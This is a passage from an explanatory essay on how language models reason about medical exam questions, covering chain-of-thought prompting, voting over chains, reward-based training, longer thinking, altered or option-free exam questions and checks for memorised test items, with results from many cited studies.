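The model also uses what it has already written as input. Suppose a question describes a patient's symptoms and asks for the right drug without naming the disease. If the model first writes "this is most likely chlamydia", it can then look for a drug that treats chlamydia, instead of having to get from symptoms to drug in one step. But if it writes down the wrong diagnosis, it will probably choose a drug for the wrong disease.

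In early medical tests, writing out steps lowered models' scores at least as much as it raised them. *Can Large Language Models Reason about Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model scored 46.0% on MedQA when it answered directly and averaged 46.1% across five prompts that asked for steps. Asking for steps lowered its score from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. Flan-PaLM didn't benefit from writing out a single chain of steps either.

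A clinician on the team read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of reasoning, 16 of which had led to the right answer. About 70% of the chains contained at least one sound step, but 62% contained a faulty one. Of the 34 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 20 included some correct reasoning, and almost half never narrowed the options down to one. Four of the 16 right answers came with wrong or missing medical knowledge, so the model could choose the right option without all the knowledge it needed.

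### A vote over several chains

Self-consistency, the vote that raised Flan-PaLM's MedQA score, needs some randomness in the model's choice of words, so that each of the k chains comes out differently. The share of chains that end in an answer also serves as an estimate of how likely that answer is:

estimated probability of answer x = (number of chains ending in x) / k

If every chain had an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least 6 out of 11 were right would be

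Σ C(11, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(11−i), for i from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to pick i chains out of 11. So the vote would raise the score from 60% to 75%.

In practice, voting over many chains of reasoning improves accuracy much less than it would if the chains were independent. Liévin and colleagues also tested Codex, a GPT-3 model with extra training on program code. It scored 56.2% on MedQA with one chain and 60.2% with a vote of 100 chains, just above the exam's pass mark of about 60%. Independent chains with the same average accuracy would have raised the score to about 90%.

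One reason is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose each chain has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and all wrong chains pick the same option. A single chain still gets 60% right on average. A majority vote of 11 chains gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 8% of the hard ones, for 54% overall. Voting lowers accuracy here because it amplifies whatever answer the model already tends to give.

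Chains also share errors, since they come from the same model. One MedQA question is about which factor most strongly suggests a poor outcome for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. InstructGPT correctly picked an abnormality in the cancer's chromosomes with one prompt, but picked the boy's age with two others. One of those two chains included the false claim that children under ten are much more likely to relapse. A majority vote among the three would have chosen the wrong answer.

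How much voting helps varies between models. In tests that Liévin and colleagues added in 2023, voting across 50 chains raised the MedQA score of Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, from 57.4% to 62.5%. Vicuna 1.5, with 13 billion parameters, did not improve with 100 chains (50.8% before, 50.4% after). As with Flan-PaLM, the size of the majority helped indicate whether an answer was right. For Codex and Llama-2, the share of chains that gave an answer was close to the actual chance that it was right.

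### Rewarding right answers

Asking for steps only draws on what a model already does. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it writes chains that more often end in the right answer. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or a multiple-choice exam. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, goes like this:

1. The model writes several chains for one question, each ending in an answer.
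2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward. If one chain out of four is right, it gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each of the others gets −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in chains with a positive result become more likely, and those in chains with a negative result less likely.
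5. The changed model writes new chains for the next questions, and the process repeats.

If all the chains are right, or all are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A training question is therefore useful only if the model gets it right some of the time but not always.

Ren and colleagues describe AlphaMed, a medical model that learned to write plausible clinical reasoning without being shown any examples of such reasoning. It was trained on multiple-choice questions and rewarded for right answers.

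But the reward depends on the answer, not on the quality of the steps. In the MedQA case of the man back from Cancun, a chain that misinterprets the negative culture but happens to end with chlamydia earns the full reward, while a careful chain with an error in its last line earns nothing. Sound steps probably lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so training should favour them on average. It will also favour any trick that works on exam questions, such as picking the option that sounds most like a typical correct answer.

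Some developers reward more than the answer. Ren and colleagues found reward schemes that also score safety and the coherence of the reasoning. MamaReason, a 2026 model for maternal and child health, was trained with separate rewards for the diagnosis, the relevant findings, the urgency and the management plan. Developers can also reward each reasoning step separately, which is known as process supervision, but then someone has to judge the steps, which in medicine is expensive and open to disagreement.

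Developers with less money can train a model to imitate the chains of a stronger one. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 196,000 medical exam and research questions and kept about 37,000 that two general models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both got wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote a chain for each. The team discarded the chains that ended in a wrong answer, which left about 23,000. They call the reasoning in these chains "verified-correct", though they checked only the final answers.

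Imitating the chains still worked well. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 61.5% on MedQA when it answered directly and 64.5% when asked to write out its steps. It scored 71.0% after training on 1,000 of the chains and 75.8% after training on all 23,000.

### A second kind of scale

Reasoning models made it possible to spend more computation on a single answer. For a model with N parameters that reads and writes T tokens in total, the cost of an answer is roughly

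C ≈ 2 × N × T

A 72-billion-parameter model that reads a 150-token question and replies with one letter uses about 22 trillion operations. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering the same question uses about 30 trillion, so the smaller model uses more computation.

A small model trained to write good chains of reasoning can also do about as well as one ten times its size. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 76.4% on MedQA when asked to write out its steps, less than a point above Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because its training material included questions from MedQA's training set. Still, buyers who wanted better answers to medical questions in 2022 mostly looked for a bigger model, and by 2025 they could also consider a small one trained to reason.

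Model size and the amount of reasoning both matter, and one study varied them separately. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, August 2025) tested the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 260 questions about eye disease. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them. The study also varied a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering.

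| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

More reasoning effort helped the smallest model most, raising its score by nearly six points. But at high effort it still did much worse than the middle model did at low effort. The largest model gained 1.5 points, or four questions, from high effort. That gain could be chance, because each configuration answered each question only once. Antaki and colleagues considered GPT-5-mini at low effort the best value.

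Comparisons between a reasoning model and an older model show larger gains, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, GPT-5 scored 87.6% on 209 questions about kidney disease and GPT-4o scored 69.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.7%. The newer models also differed from the older ones in training data and probably in size, which could account for part of the 18- and 21-point gaps.

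Running one product in two modes gives a cleaner comparison. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a UK exam for hospital doctors between December 2025 and February 2026, asking each question three times in each mode. The Instant mode got 94.8% right and the Thinking mode 97.2%. Thinking was right in most attempts on six questions where Instant wasn't, and the reverse happened on one. That difference was not statistically significant, although an analysis of all the individual answers did favour Thinking. Instant made so few mistakes that this exam couldn't have shown a large benefit from Thinking.

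### Asking for steps on clinical records

Unlike exam questions, hospital notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and old problems that no longer matter. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing patients, extracting facts from notes, assigning billing-style codes and writing summaries. Each model did every task twice, once told to give only the answer and once told to work step by step.

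The step-by-step instruction lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Models that scored lower without the instruction generally lost more. Model size was a poor predictor of the change in score. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost 8.7 points, while a Qwen3 model with 4 billion gained 2.2, the largest gain.

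Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in four models, including GPT-4o. Cases with the longest written reasoning had the largest losses in performance compared with direct answers to the same cases. Numbers, units and abbreviations for lab tests were more common in chains that ended in a wrong answer. Losses were smaller when chains stuck to the medical concepts in the record. On three tasks with hospital records, OpenAI's o3 flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of those of the other three models. A clinician who checked a sample confirmed nearly all the errors it flagged, and noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current.

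This fits the idea that a model's later steps build on its earlier mistakes. If it miscopies a platelet count in the second line, everything after that relies on the wrong number. But some of the loss may have little to do with reasoning. The team scored many tasks with programs that look for an answer in a particular form or compare the wording with a reference text, and a model may be more likely to get the form wrong after writing a page of analysis.

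The study tested the effect of an instruction to write out steps, so its results are not evidence against reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before answering with or without that instruction. Some of the models came in two modes, which can be compared directly. With the plain instruction, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 33.9 in its ordinary mode and 40.0 in its thinking mode. The 235-billion-parameter version scored 39.2 and 41.6. Training to reason therefore seems to have helped on clinical text, and more so in the smaller model, even though asking for steps usually hurt.

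### Clinicians' reading of the chains

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions. The model got 93 right. A clinician on the team analysed its reasoning, concentrating on the seven errors.

In most of those, the model interpreted the case correctly but made an error late in its reasoning. For a 68-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and sudden leg pain, it identified that a clot had cut off blood to his leg and that he needed urgent treatment, but it chose surgery to remove the clot. The right next step was heparin, a drug that keeps the clot from growing while the team prepares. In another case, niacin, a drug for high cholesterol, made a woman's skin flush. The model identified the cause but chose to replace the niacin with a different drug, when a painkiller such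 as ibuprofen would have controlled the flushing.

The oddest error came on a question about a vomiting three-week-old baby. The model's written reasoning reached the correct option, A, but the model then answered B. The answer alone would have misled a doctor, who might have caught the mistake by reading the reasoning. A single case is little evidence of how faithful written reasoning is in general.

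Moëll and colleagues judged the reasoning to be sound in the correct cases they analysed. But they concentrated on the errors, so we can't use their review to estimate how often the model reached a right answer by bad steps.

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined this more systematically. Medical experts wrote out the steps needed to answer 500 difficult questions. Other experts then rated how many of those steps appeared in the explanations of 12 models. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69.2%. Google's much smaller MedGemma-27B answered only 38.4% correctly but had the best reasoning score, covering about 76% of the steps. Some correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, and across the questions, correct answers correlated only moderately with well-rated reasoning (about 0.44).

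The result undermines using exam accuracy to measure how good a model's stated reasons are. When training rewards only the final answer, developers have little reason to expect the two to improve together. But it would be rash to conclude that MedGemma reasons better than o3, because the experts' scoring counts necessary steps that are present and doesn't subtract for false ones. A thorough explanation can therefore score well and still reach the wrong answer. OpenAI also hides o3's full chain of reasoning, so the experts probably graded a shorter account of it.

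### Whether longer thinking improves medical answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether models answer medical questions more accurately when allowed to write more tokens before answering. Accuracy rose with the limit up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. They also replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", which forces the model to continue. This had improved answers in mathematics, but it had almost no effect on average on the medical questions.

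Making the model reason again sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. One question described a girl whose kidneys had joined at the bottom and asked which artery stops such kidneys from moving up into their normal position before birth. The model first gave the right answer, the inferior mesenteric artery. When it was made to reason again, it recalled incorrect information and changed its answer.

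Another question depended on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal, a small artery near the nose, branches from the internal carotid. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 chains lacked this fact. It produced the longest reasoning of the three models compared and got the answer wrong. The same model trained on 23,000 chains answered correctly after a short chain, as did a model with 32 billion parameters. Arithmetic can be redone and checked, but longer reasoning can't supply an anatomical fact that a model never learned. Scale still helps here because larger models tend to store more facts.

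The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on questions that depend on factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest reasoning setting, with almost no change in accuracy, and GPT-5 mini made up more facts when it reasoned for longer. In mathematics, much longer reasoning can help. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a model that could write up to 128,000 tokens reliably solved several competition problems that it rarely solved with shorter reasoning.

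Extra computation may help more when it is used for separate attempts than for one long chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that prompting mid-sized models to keep thinking raised accuracy at first but then lowered it, while a vote over several chains gave steadier gains. In medicine, the gains from extra computation look modest. *RAR²* (2025), a system that looks up medical texts while it reasons, gained at most about two points on MedQA and MedBullets from repeating the process.

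A limit on the length of a model's thinking can also distort a test by making thinking look harmful. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested their adapted version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The two cases in a pair are similar but differ in details that change the diagnosis, and the model has to get both right. It succeeded on 53.5% of pairs without thinking and 45.2% with up to 3,000 tokens of thinking.

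But in 94 of the 434 cases the model gave no usable answer, mostly because it reached the limit while still reasoning. When the team made it stop and answer in those cases, its score rose to 63.6%, ten points higher than without thinking. The unfinished reasoning usually contained the model's answer already. A simple program found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the 94 unfinished chains, and in 67 of those the diagnosis matched the model's eventual answer. Many of the chains repeated the same diagnosis over and over.

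Reinforcement learning contributed little to this result. Before it, when the model had only imitated example chains of reasoning, it scored 60.8% with its answers completed, six pairs fewer than afterward. Getting the model to finish its answers raised its score by 40 pairs. A hospital that caps the length of a reasoning model's output to save time or money could therefore get worse answers than with reasoning turned off, unless the software also makes the model give a diagnosis when it reaches the limit.

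## Altered exam questions, hidden answer options and memorised questions

A model can pick the right option on an exam in at least three ways: it can work through the case, recognise the answer among the options, or remember the question from its training data. All three earn the same mark, so researchers have tried to separate them by changing the questions and checking how many marks the models still earn.

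Most of these experiments rest on an argument from brittleness:

1. A model that works out its answers from the medical facts should do about as well after a change that leaves those facts alone.
2. Scores fall after such a change.
3. So the model earned some of its original marks in another way.

A lower score on altered questions may not show poor reasoning, because a change can leave the patient's details the same and still make the question harder, even for a doctor who reasons well. To separate added difficulty from poor reasoning, researchers need to know how much people's scores fall after the same change, and few of these studies measured that.

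### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was right, which left 68 questions. In March and April 2025, the team gave six models both versions of these questions and told them to write out a chain of thought.

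| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Three other models | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 26 to 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because both versions need the same clinical reasoning, but the altered version can also require a harder judgement. The correct answer to a MedQA question is the best option listed. For the man with a clot in his leg, a reader can choose heparin just by judging it better than immediate surgery. If "None of the other answers" replaced heparin, the reader would have to decide whether surgery is wrong enough to reject. The removal of 32 questions at the clinician's check also suggests this, since in some of them another option presumably became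 acceptable once the best one was gone.

No people took the altered test, so nobody knows how much of the fall in scores comes from added difficulty. Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model answered the same altered questions. One of the three models in the middle row matched DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions, with 63 of 68 right, but got 40 right on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-R1 got 57. Training to reason may explain this difference, as the two reasoning models' scores fell least, but those models also differ from the others in age and training data.

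Even Llama, which scored 43%, must have done more than look for familiar answers. A model that always picked the most plausible diagnosis or treatment on the list would have got every altered question wrong, but Llama rejected all three remaining options in 29 cases.

Bedi and colleagues warn that a system whose score falls this far would be unreliable in clinics, where unusual presentations are common. But their change made the exam unusual without altering the patients it described, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would handle an unusual patient.

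Shuffling the options is a cleaner change, since the order shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling changed 59.1% of a medical language model's answers to MedMCQA questions. The model chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was right only 32.2% of the time. Shuffling doesn't make the questions harder, so added difficulty can't explain these results. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain them either, unless the model remembered only the letter of the right answer, because a model that remembered the wording would have chosen it in any position. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models reply with the text of the answer instead of a letter.

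### When the familiar answer is wrong

Kim and colleagues changed the medical content of the questions rather than their format. Their test, mARC-QA, has 100 new multiple-choice questions based on the *Einstellung* effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when it no longer works. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1940s.

One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, a detail that often leads to a brain haemorrhage in medical exam questions. But this patient has no brain, so can't have one. Other questions give a lab result just past the usual treatment threshold for a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. The team kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

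Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, which date from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and o1 (48%). In answer to a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested repeating the measurement on the patient's forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

The physician baseline makes this test more convincing than most. The questions are hard, since physicians missed a third of them, but the best models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than the physicians.

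The models and the physicians also found different questions hard. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, the physicians averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73%, but DeepSeek-R1's overall score implies that it got about 52%, so the questions that were easier for physicians were no easier for the model. This is a reason not to interpret a model's exam score like a doctor's. An examiner who sees that a student can handle difficult cases can usually assume that the student would also try to wake an unconscious patient, but GPT-4o missed a question that depended on doing so. The difference between models and physicians could also be useful. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, apparently because it kept to the facts in the question and most physicians did not.

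In the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, larger models generally scored higher and were less overconfident. Kim and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking each question 15 times and checking how often a model repeated the same wrong answer. In the Llama 3.1 family, however, the model with 405 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 70 billion, which they think may be due to compression of the larger model. Some models with extra medical training scored close to zero because their answers went off topic, which is a different failure from being misled by a familiar pattern.

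Kim and colleagues concede that they haven't shown that the *Einstellung* effect causes the errors, and that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. Because their test was built to expose a weakness, it can show that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter on a ward.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, tried a similar idea on newer models and more ordinary illnesses. They built 5,383 pairs of synthetic cases covering 49 conditions. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's details but replaces the findings that separate the diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the right answer. When models had diagnosed the first case correctly, GPT-5 wrongly repeated that diagnosis for the second 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. GPT-5 switched to the correct diagnosis only 29% of the time, and in the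 remaining pairs it named a third condition.

MedEinst argues that stronger models have stronger expectations and so are more easily trapped, but its results within a single model family don't support this. Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters repeated the first diagnosis 54%, 43% and 43% of the time, so larger models did no worse, though there was no improvement above 32 billion parameters. The share of pairs in which both diagnoses were right stayed between 11% and 12% at all three sizes.

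These figures may exaggerate the problem. The team started from cases in which the right diagnosis and its rival were almost equally probable, and even GPT-5 got only 54% of the unaltered cases right. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them sound, but they didn't diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human score for comparison. The result also depends heavily on how researchers make the pairs. GPT-5 got both cases right in 16% of the MedEinst pairs, while the adapted Gemma 4 model scored 64% on MamaReason's pairs of mothers and children, which also differ in decisive details.

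### Checking the knowledge separately

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use a fact it has. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to tell these causes apart. They gave six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 40 short clinical passages, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the passage implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open ("neutral"). They also used separate true-or-false questions to check whether the models had the knowledge each item required.

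In one example, a 68-year-old woman with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. According to the statement, the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected label is "contradiction", because metformin could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in her blood. Models nearly always recognised this danger when asked about it directly, but they sometimes overlooked it when judging the statement and answered "neutral".

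Across the whole test, models answered 92% of the knowledge checks correctly but only 20% to 25% of the reasoning items, depending on the averaging method. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it, and that scaling alone won't provide that structure.

The gap is striking, but the answer key is doubtful. Random choice among the three labels would score 33%. The models scored well below that yet gave the same label in 87% of repeated attempts, so their labels probably follow a different interpretation from the one used in the key. In one passage, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with an antibacterial cream, and there was no comparison group. The statement to be labelled is that the cream speeds healing. The template for these items gives "contradiction" as the correct label, but the paper's discussion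 treats "neutral" as correct. The paper's definition of contradiction also supports "neutral", since the cream could speed healing even if 8 of 20 wounds healed in that time.

The instructions also differed. The prompt for the knowledge checks included an instruction to use established medical knowledge, while the prompt for the reasoning items included only a question about how the statement related to the passage. A model that left kidney guidelines out of its answer may have been following instructions. Oddly, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, did worst on the knowledge checks but best on the items about clinical risk, where o3 scored zero. The small model probably spread its answers across the labels and so matched the key by chance more often. It is unlikely to be better at judging risk.

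Some of the failures still look real. One passage listed side effects among 70 patients, including 20 cases of pain at the injection site and three heart attacks. One answer accepted that the pain posed the highest risk because it was the most common. In another passage, a woman had fever, pain in her side and bacteria in her urine, but her physician blamed a pulled muscle. One answer rejected the obvious infection because the physician had suggested something else, which would be a problem in a system meant to give a second opinion. Jullien and colleagues used ten items for each type of reasoning and call their conclusions indicative rather than definitive. Pairing each problem with a check of the knowledge behind it is a good method, and it deserves a larger test with labels that clinicians agree on.

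### Hiding the answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) reported the most recent of these experiments in *From Small to Large*. In September 2026 they tested 14 models on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, then added two openly available models because OpenAI and Qwen don't disclose the sizes of their larger models.

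With the options visible, the larger models scored an average of 8.7 points higher than the smaller ones. The lead was 13.4 points on MedBullets but only 1.3 on PubMedQA. Replacing the two models of undisclosed size with the openly available ones reduced the overall lead to 7.2 points. All six larger models and two of the six smaller ones beat the 87% that the study uses as the human expert score on MedQA. No model reached the expert score of 90% on MedMCQA.

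The choice of small model mattered even more than size. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, although they are almost equally large. The difference matters to hospitals that keep patient data on their own machines and can't run the largest models. A majority vote among the 12 paired models scored 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best single model, and cost about ten times as much.

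Nananukul and Kejriwal then asked the same questions without the options, leaving out PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of these judgements, agreed with 49 and considered the other borderline.

Hiding the answer options lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 23.9 points, and MedGemma 4B the most, 40.0. The gap between larger and smaller models widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 91.9% to 55.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 94.7% to 76.5%, so the gap between them grew from 2.8 to 21.3 points. Anyone who chose the smaller model for its similar multiple-choice score would have greatly underestimated how much worse it does without the options.

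Blind guessing explains little of the fall. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

and a score of 82.3% implies that k is about 76%. Guessing therefore accounts for about six of the 31 points. The rest must come from somewhere else, such as eliminating implausible options or recognising the right one. Nananukul and Kejriwal take this as the most direct explanation, but there are at least two others.

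First, some questions have no single answer without their options. One MedMCQA question asks which statement about a child's molar is true, which nobody can answer without seeing the statements. The US licensing exam has the same problem. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is a fair question above a list of five lab tests, but it has many defensible answers without the list. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, removed the options from 100 of the exam's questions, and a group of physicians threw out those that had become ambiguous, leaving 71 for the comparison. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in.

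However, ambiguity can't explain the whole result. Without the options, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 76.5% of the MedQA questions correctly, so at least that many can be answered, while MedGemma 4B answered 43.1%. On the same questions, the two models were 9 points apart with the options and 33 points apart without them.

Second, the models may have reasoned less when the options were hidden. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without, counting both prompt and answer. The two MedGemma models, which lost the most points, used the fewest tokens without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training made these models more dependent on the options, but shorter reasoning could have had the same effect. Shorter reasoning isn't the main cause across all the models, though, because Qwen 3.7 Plus lost 28.9 points while still using about three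 quarters as many tokens per question as it did with the options.

How much the gap between larger and smaller models widens also depends on the measure used. This table averages the six models in each group and gives the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for every wrong one).

| | Larger models | Smaller models | Gap in points | Odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 87.3% | 77.2% | 10.1 | 6.9 and 3.4 | 2.0 |
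| Without options | 57.6% | 44.2% | 13.4 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.7 |

The larger models' advantage grew in percentage points but not as an odds ratio. Part of the growth is arithmetic, because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in points. A hospital would probably care more about the gap in points, since it corresponds to extra wrong answers per hundred questions. But the wider gap isn't good evidence that smaller models are fundamentally more dependent on the answer options.

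### What people lose, and what brittleness proves

Medical students also do worse without answer options. Mee and colleagues compared the two formats in a real exam, assigning them at random so that no student saw the same question twice. The questions were generally harder without options. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled results from six groups totalling 1,191 students. Scores were about half a standard deviation lower without options, but this difference could have been due to chance. When the team left out one study with the opposite result, the difference grew to 0.86 standard deviations and was clearly significant.

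A fall in a model's score doesn't by itself show that the model was matching patterns, because the same reasoning would apply to medical students. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to show that the model's score falls more than people's scores do on the same questions. None of the studies that hid or replaced options did this. The effect on students was measured in standard deviations and on different questions, so it can't be compared with a model's fall of 31 points.

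The results still matter for clinical use, even if people's scores would fall as much. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) note in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* that doctors aren't given a list of choices in practice. A model that has to name the diagnosis itself will do worse than its exam score suggests, whatever the reason. Comparing treatments that the user has already listed is closer to the exam.

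Defenders of the models can also argue that human reasoning relies on familiar patterns. Kim and colleagues accept that people are prone to the *Einstellung* effect, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared 25 language models with people on everyday questions, argues that models and people share mechanisms. This is a good reply to the claim that pattern matching can't be reasoning, but it does less to justify inferring a model's clinical ability from its exam score. Examiners can rely on the licensing exam for people because they have long experience of how those who pass it go on to behave, and the mARC-QA results suggest that this experience doesn't carry over to models.

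Brittleness on altered questions also proves less about reasoning than it may seem to, because these tests measure whether a model's answers depend on the facts, not how it reaches them. A model could reason in steps and still fail because it reasons badly, or pass without reasoning in steps because it has learned enough patterns to cover the altered cases. Most models also kept a good part of their score after each change, which suggests that they use a mixture of methods or that their reasoning works only in some cases.

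### Memorised questions

Contamination is hard to rule out for exams that anyone can find online. Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer options of a question and asked it to reconstruct the question. They reasoned that a model that can do this has probably seen the question before.

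The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 9.3%. Models with higher exam scores reconstructed more questions, with a correlation of 0.87. That could be because models got their exam scores by remembering the questions, but it could also be because better models are better at inferring a question from its answer options.

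The MedQA question about a man back from Cancun could be reconstructed by inference alone. Its answer options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium. From these, a well-read student might guess that the question is about a patient with white blood cells in the urine and a culture that grows nothing. A question based on that guess would count as a success, because the judge only required the new question to test the same knowledge. On average, the accepted reconstructions contained less than a fifth of the original wording, even when rare words were given more weight.

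Further checks suggest that the models inferred the questions rather than remembered them. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it found that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and that none reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak because the models had been told not to invent patient details. A better check gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to write the rest. Only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording, and naming the dataset, which should help a model that had memorised the text, made no difference.

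Memory doesn't seem to be responsible for most of the marks, because accuracy didn't collapse on questions that a model couldn't reconstruct. With the options visible, models averaged 81.0% on those questions and 88.4% on the ones they could reconstruct. Without the options, the averages were 48.4% and 62.9%. Easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which could explain these gaps without any benefit from familiarity. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly.

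They also looked at the questions that the larger model of a pair got right and the smaller one missed. If larger models did better because they had memorised more, they should be able to reconstruct these questions especially often. In all six pairs, the larger model reconstructed a smaller share of these questions than of questions in general, by 6.5 points on average. This fits the view that the advantage of size isn't mainly memory, but the comparison is a little unfair because questions that a smaller model misses tend to be harder, and models reconstruct hard questions less often anyway. A comparison with equally hard questions would be more convincing.

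Errors in the answer keys provide another clue about whether the models had memorised the test. All 12 models in the six pairs missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys without seeing the models' answers and judged 65 of the 107 keyed answers to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A model that had memorised the test and its key would have repeated the key's mistakes, but none of the 12 did, at least on these questions. The errors also cap scores at about 96.5%, so differences of a point between the best models mean very little.

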